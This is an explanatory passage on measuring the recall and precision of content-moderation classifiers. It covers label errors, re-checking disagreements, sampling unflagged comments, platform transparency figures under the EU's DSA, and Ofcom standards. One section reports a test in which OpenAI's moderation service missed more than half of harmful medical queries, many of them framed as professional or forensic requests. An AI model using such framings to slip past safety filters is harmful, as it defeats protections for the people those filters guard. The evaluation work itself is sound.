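With labels like those in the example, label errors could easily explain why one strong classifier scores 0.70 and another 0.75. But all the classifiers in a comparison are scored against the same labels, and label errors can't explain very wide gaps. In the experiments by Juuti and colleagues, versions of BERT had recalls from 0 to 0.65 on the same 211 threats, which is too wide a range to come from label errors.

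The Jigsaw threat labels are also unlikely to include many assigned at random. If a share q of the labelled threats were ordinary comments, a classifier would on average rank them no higher than other ordinary comments, so its ROC AUC could be no higher than about 1 − q / 2. In the example, q is 29% and the limit is 0.85. Juuti and colleagues' best version of BERT reached 0.977, so q is at most about 5%, or ten of the 211 threats. Raters could still have mislabelled angry comments that read like threats, since a classifier would rank those high too. The ROC AUC also doesn't show how many threats the raters missed.

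### Re-checking the disagreements

The usual reply to the objection is to re-label the comments on which the classifier and raters disagree, which takes little work. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the 300 threats and raises 100 false alarms on harmless comments, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. It disagrees with the raters on only about 300 of the 100,000 comments. The table shows its scores if experts correctly re-label the comments in dispute.

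| | Original labels | After re-checking disagreements | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Re-checking the labels removes most of the error. Measured recall is still slightly too high, because 12 threats that both the raters and the detector missed remain labelled harmless.

The bias is much larger if the detector and the raters miss the same threats, such as those without offensive words. The earlier detector finds the 240 threats the raters found and none of the other 60. Re-checking the comments on which it and the raters disagree would clear the 100 wrongly marked comments but find none of the 60 missed threats. Measured recall would rise from 71% to 100%, although true recall is 80%. Overstating recall is the worse mistake for a rare harm, because the site's operators would believe they were catching every threat.

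Medical researchers call this method discrepancy analysis, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that it is generally not recommended because its estimates are biased. Newer versions also re-test some cases where the two tests agreed, but it is still unclear whether that removes enough of the bias.

By Guo's figures, re-checking only the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong would find about a fifth of the wrong labels. Re-checking every error of one ordinary classifier would find roughly 60%, missing the wrong labels that the classifier agreed with. The exact shares may differ for threats, since these figures come from images with a thousand possible classes.

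The benchmark by Mo and colleagues has a similar problem. Three language models labelled each conversation, and the researchers accepted the label for the 20,133 conversations where all three agreed on the verdict and the categories. If all three misjudged a harm in the same way, the wrong label would stay in the benchmark, and a guardrail that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

Re-checking only one classifier's errors also biases the comparison in its favour. An equally good detector that finds a different 80% of the threats would score 80% recall on the corrected labels, against 83% for the detector whose errors were re-checked. About ten of the other detector's correct flags would still count as false alarms. Researchers can avoid this by pooling the examples where any classifier in the comparison disagrees with the original labels, then re-labelling them.

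They also need to re-check some comments that nobody flagged. A plain random sample would contain too few threats, because in the example only about one such comment in 8,300 is a threat. Drawing most of the sample from unflagged comments with fairly high threat scores is more efficient, as long as the results are then weighted to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample also has to include some low-scoring comments, because a classifier gives low scores to the threats it doesn't recognise.

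Re-checking labels will not settle cases where people disagree about what counts as a threat. Researchers can write a definition of a threat and label by it, or measure recall separately on the threats that all raters agreed on. This second measurement requires the individual votes, because the models that Bazaid and Zubiaga trained on disagreement could not reliably identify the contested comments. Civil Comments already gives the fraction of raters who chose each label, so researchers could measure this for its threats.

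## What can be measured in systems already in use

Moderators can measure a classifier's precision by reading the comments it flags and judging whether each one is a threat. This review doesn't measure recall, because the threats the classifier missed are among the comments nobody reads.

A site could label a random sample of all its comments instead. If threats were as common as in the Jigsaw data, it would need about 32,000 comments to get 100 threats. Labeling the sample at ten seconds a comment would take about 90 hours. If only one comment in 3,000 is a threat, the sample would need 300,000 comments.

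### Estimating the misses

Suppose a site receives a million comments in a month. Its classifier flags 5,000 of them, and moderators find that 2,000 of those are threats. The site then labels a random 5,000 of the 995,000 unflagged comments and finds two more threats. The estimated number of missed threats is 2 / 5,000 × 995,000 = 398, so

recall = 2,000 / (2,000 + 398) = 83%.

The recall estimate is uncertain because the sample contains only two threats. A count of two is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per sample, which corresponds to between 48 and 1,438 missed threats. The 95% range for recall is therefore about 58% to 98%. The table shows how this range changes with other samples.

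| Unflagged comments labelled | Threats found | Estimated recall | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 73% to 100% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 83% | 58% to 98% |
| 50,000 | 20 | 83% | 76% to 89% |

Finding no threats in a sample is only weak evidence that the classifier misses none. With ten times as many labels, the range of plausible recall values is narrow enough to distinguish 83% from 70%, but perhaps not from 80%.

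User reports are an easy way to set an upper bound on recall. If a classifier correctly flags 2,000 threats and users report 150 real ones that it missed, its recall is at most 2,000 / 2,150, or 93%. User reports can't set a lower bound, because many threats may go unreported.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, worked out how many unflagged comments a site must label to estimate, to within 20% and with 95% confidence, the share that are harmful. The last row extends their formula to the example above.

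| Harmful share of unflagged comments | Comments to label |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 865 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |
| 0.04% | about 240,000 |

They also built a simple moderation filter to test their methods on. It removes comments containing any of ten keywords. On 1.7 million Civil Comments, of which 5.9% were toxic, the filter had nearly 95% accuracy and 58% precision, but it caught only a third of the toxic comments. Labeling every comment non-toxic would have been 94.1% accurate.

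### Sampling by score

Sampling more heavily from high-scoring comments, as described for re-labelling, also reduces the work here. The site groups the unflagged comments by score and multiplies the share of threats in each group's sample by the size of the group. Adding the results gives an estimate of how many threats were missed. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, because people decide which of the sampled comments are threats.

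Wei and colleagues recommend dividing the comments into groups of equal size and labeling a small pilot sample from each. They use the pilot to find which groups mix harmful and harmless comments, then take most of the remaining sample from those groups. In their simulations, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as a plain random sample. They sorted the comments with RoBERTa, a far better classifier than the keyword filter they were auditing. A site that already moderates with its best classifier has no better one to sort with, so it will probably save fewer labels.

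The low-scoring comments remain a problem. Suppose the site in the example takes the 45,000 unflagged comments with the highest scores, labels 2,500 of them and finds 20 threats. It labels another 2,500 from the remaining 950,000 and finds none. The site then estimates that it missed 360 threats, all in the high-scoring group, and that its recall is 85%.

Under the usual variance formula, which Wei and colleagues also give, a group with no threats in its sample adds no uncertainty, which would put recall between about 78% and 90%. But finding no threats in 2,500 comments is consistent with as many as 1,400 among the other 950,000, and recall could then be as low as 53%. The narrower range is right only if low-scoring comments contain practically no threats. The site can't assume this, because low-scoring comments may include politely worded threats. Ranking the comments with a second, differently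 trained classifier might move some of these threats to the top.

Wei and colleagues also estimated recall for personal attacks in six Reddit forums. They treated every comment that moderators removed as a personal attack, so their figures are upper limits. Even so, recall was only 10% in r/politics and 13% in r/AskReddit. It was 84% in r/legaladvice, but that figure is inflated because moderators there also remove many off-topic comments.

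The published ranges look too narrow. The range for r/legaladvice is 81% to 86%, but the estimate comes from 400 labelled comments, only six of which were attacks. The uncertainty from having only six attacks would by itself give a range of roughly 70% to 93%. The gap between r/politics and r/legaladvice is far too large for wider ranges to affect the comparison.

### When the traffic changes

Recall estimates also go out of date. The flagged comments may look the same whether people are making fewer threats or wording them in ways the classifier doesn't detect. The table continues the example of a million comments a month.

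| | First month | Half as many threats | Classifier catches half as many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments flagged | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Threats among them | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Threats missed | 398 | 199 | 1,398 |
| Recall | 83% | 83% | 42% |

A site that reviews only flagged comments can't tell apart the cases in the last two columns. A fresh sample of 5,000 unflagged comments would contain about one threat in the first case and about seven in the second, which is usually enough to reveal a problem.

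Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of it, or Meta might have become better at finding it, or might have wrongly acted on more innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the increase was probably wrongful removals. Successful appeals don't measure how much, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal.

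Thresholds can go out of date too. If a supplier updates its model and threat scores fall slightly, a site that keeps its old threshold will miss more threats. The site could detect this by re-scoring a fixed set of labelled comments after each update, but this wouldn't test for new kinds of threat, which the old comments don't contain.

### Tests of Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service

Outsiders can't sample a site's unflagged comments, but they can send labelled text to a moderation service and see what it flags. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan did this with Perspective in November 2022, using 448,000 Civil Comments (*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, 2023). Perspective's toxicity classifier was 92% accurate.

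About 11% of those comments were toxic, so labeling every comment non-toxic would have been about 89% accurate. Perspective made about 36,000 errors on a set with about 50,000 toxic comments. From accuracy alone, its recall could be anywhere from about 27%, if every error was a miss, to 100%, if every error was a false alarm. The accuracy figure also covers toxicity in general, so it is even less informative about threats.

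Perspective was also more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the comment disclosed someone's race or ethnicity. The correlation was only 0.12, but it was enough to change a research result. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues used Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, after controlling for identity disclosure. When they used human labels, they found no such relationship. A site looking for identity hate has particular reason to check for these errors, because many of the comments it needs to judge mention race or ethnicity.

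Perspective closes at the end of December 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) discusses what the closure means for research that used Perspective as a measuring tool. Sites that switch will need new thresholds, since a score of 0.8 from one service may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. Until Perspective closes, they can run both services on the same comments and label a sample of those where the two disagree and some that neither flags.

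OpenAI's moderation service, which developers use to screen text, had low recall in a test on medical queries. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, sent it 1,100 harmful queries, on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal doses, and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam. The table compares it with Llama Guard 3-1B, a small guardrail model. The last two rows are calculated for a site where 1% of queries are harmful.

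| | OpenAI's service | Llama Guard 3-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful queries blocked, of 1,100 | 506 (46.0%) | 1,085 (98.6%) |
| Harmless queries blocked, of 1,000 | 2 (0.2%) | 74 (7.4%) |
| Precision | 70% | 12% |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 92.7% |

OpenAI's service would be more accurate on such a site, even though it would miss over half of the harmful queries. Llama Guard would catch nearly all of them, but it would raise about 14 extra false alarms for each extra harmful query it caught. Llama Guard is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

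The test was meant to be difficult, and about 40% of the harmful queries had a professional or forensic framing, such as a request for help with a toxicology report. The harmless exam questions may have been easier to recognise as harmless than what real users ask, so false alarms could be more common in practice. Even on this data, two false alarms in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.7%, which would lower the service's precision from 70% to about 39%.

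Li and colleagues tested ten categories of harm, with 110 queries in each, but they don't break down the service's results by category. The service could have blocked every query in four categories, 66 in a fifth and none in the other five, and the total blocked would still be 506. The category results for Iris, described earlier, are much more useful to someone choosing a service, because they show which harms it misses.

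### What EU law asks platforms to report

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a platform could satisfy this wording by reporting a high accuracy that shows little about how it handles harmful content. They argued that the law should be read as requiring precision, which reflects freedom of expression, and recall, which reflects protection from harm.

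*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) later made the rules more specific by introducing reporting templates that platforms have had to use since July 2025. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. The largest platforms must also break these figures down by EU language. Platforms may add separate figures for text, images, audio and video, but the templates don't require recall by type of harm, so a platform can comply without disclosing how many threats it misses.

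The instructions also call for recall "for automatically removed content", but a platform can't calculate recall from removed content alone, because recall also depends on the harmful content the system failed to remove. The regulation requires platforms to describe their method, but it doesn't specify how to look for harmful content the system missed.

Davy argues that the DSA requires the wrong metrics and that the accuracy indicators published so far are essentially meaningless. Davy overlooks that the templates explicitly call for precision and recall, but the first reports to use the templates largely support the criticism.

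### What eight platforms disclosed

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported for July to December 2025. Most look excellent, but they can't all be measuring the same thing. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test items broke the rules:

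violating share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The numerator is the error rate, and the denominator is the number of errors per violating item. The last column of the table shows the result of this formula for the platforms' own figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
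| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

(The limits for Facebook and Instagram assume that Meta rounded its figures to two decimal places.)

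The always-no baseline would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.92% on the same items. By YouTube's own figures, its system catches about one violating item in 670. This recall is so low that YouTube may have defined the term unusually, especially since it reported 99.96% recall for advertisements.

At the other end, rule-breaking posts surely don't make up three quarters of everything posted on X or Pinterest. Those platforms probably tested their systems on content that users or other systems had already flagged as suspicious. The four platforms with the lowest implied shares of rule-breaking content also have the four lowest recalls. Prevalence by itself doesn't affect recall, so a likely explanation is that the other platforms left most unflagged content out of their tests.

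TikTok's figures support this. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed as correct. These percentages exactly match the recall and precision in the table. If "violating content" means content that TikTok eventually removed, the 93.8% is automation's share of its removals, and a threat that neither its systems nor its moderators found would not count as a miss.

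Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, because that precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 89%. Snapchat may have calculated the figures on different data, or averaged them over different systems. The same could be true of other platforms, so the implied shares are only a rough guide.

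Comparisons by language are also difficult. Only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X broke their figures down by language, and X covered just seven of the EU's 24 languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

### Can recall by type of harm be recovered?

The reports count moderation decisions by type of harm. The European Commission says readers can now easily compare platforms' decision counts in areas such as cyber violence and scams. Platforms also have to send a record of each decision to a public database, where Trujillo and colleagues found 630 million records from these eight platforms for the six months.

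These records leave out everything the platforms missed. Suppose a platform reports 10,000 actions against threats, 9,000 of them justified. Its recall is 90% if it missed 1,000 other threats and about 15% if it missed 50,000, but the report would look the same in both cases. Overall recall doesn't help either, since missing every threat would barely lower it.

The counts are unreliable. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding advertisements, but the database has 0.17 million. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million, and the database has 0.15 million.

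A change in what a platform counts can also look like a change in moderation. TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million pieces of content for breaking its Community Guidelines in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Mobile Marketing Reads reports about 112 million removals, but that total covers more sets of rules and includes comments for the first time.

Meta comes closest to publishing what is needed. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The report also estimates the prevalence of separate types of harm by sampling content people have seen. For nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

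That sample includes harmful content that Meta failed to remove, so it provides information about misses that a count of removals doesn't. But it measures how often people see such content, and calculating recall requires the number of missed posts. One post with a million views affects the estimate as much as a million posts with one view each. That is reasonable for content that does more harm the more people see it, but it works badly for threats, because a threat that only its target reads can do serious harm and will hardly affect the estimate.

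To let readers calculate recall for each type of harm, Meta would also need to publish the precision of its enforcement for each type and an estimate of how many violating posts are still on the site. It could make that estimate by sampling posts at random instead of sampling what people see.

### The British approach

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom can require platforms to use approved technology to detect terrorism and child sexual abuse content. In its *Consultation* (2024), Ofcom asked what minimum standards of accuracy this technology should meet. It published *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) alongside its advice to the government in May 2026. Ofcom backed accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).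 An audit can check whether a developer tested its system properly, but it may not produce a separate estimate of recall.

The standards don't cover threats or identity hate in general. Ofcom has proposed wider rules on automated detection, which would also apply to grooming, fraud and encouraging suicide. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* criticises the proposed rules partly because of the trade-off between precision and recall. It adds that such tools often lack the context needed to judge whether a post is illegal.

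Ofcom (2026) accepted a commitment from X to review suspected illegal hate and terrorism content within an average of 24 hours after someone reports it through X's dedicated UK tool. The target concerns review speed and doesn't cover posts that nobody reports.
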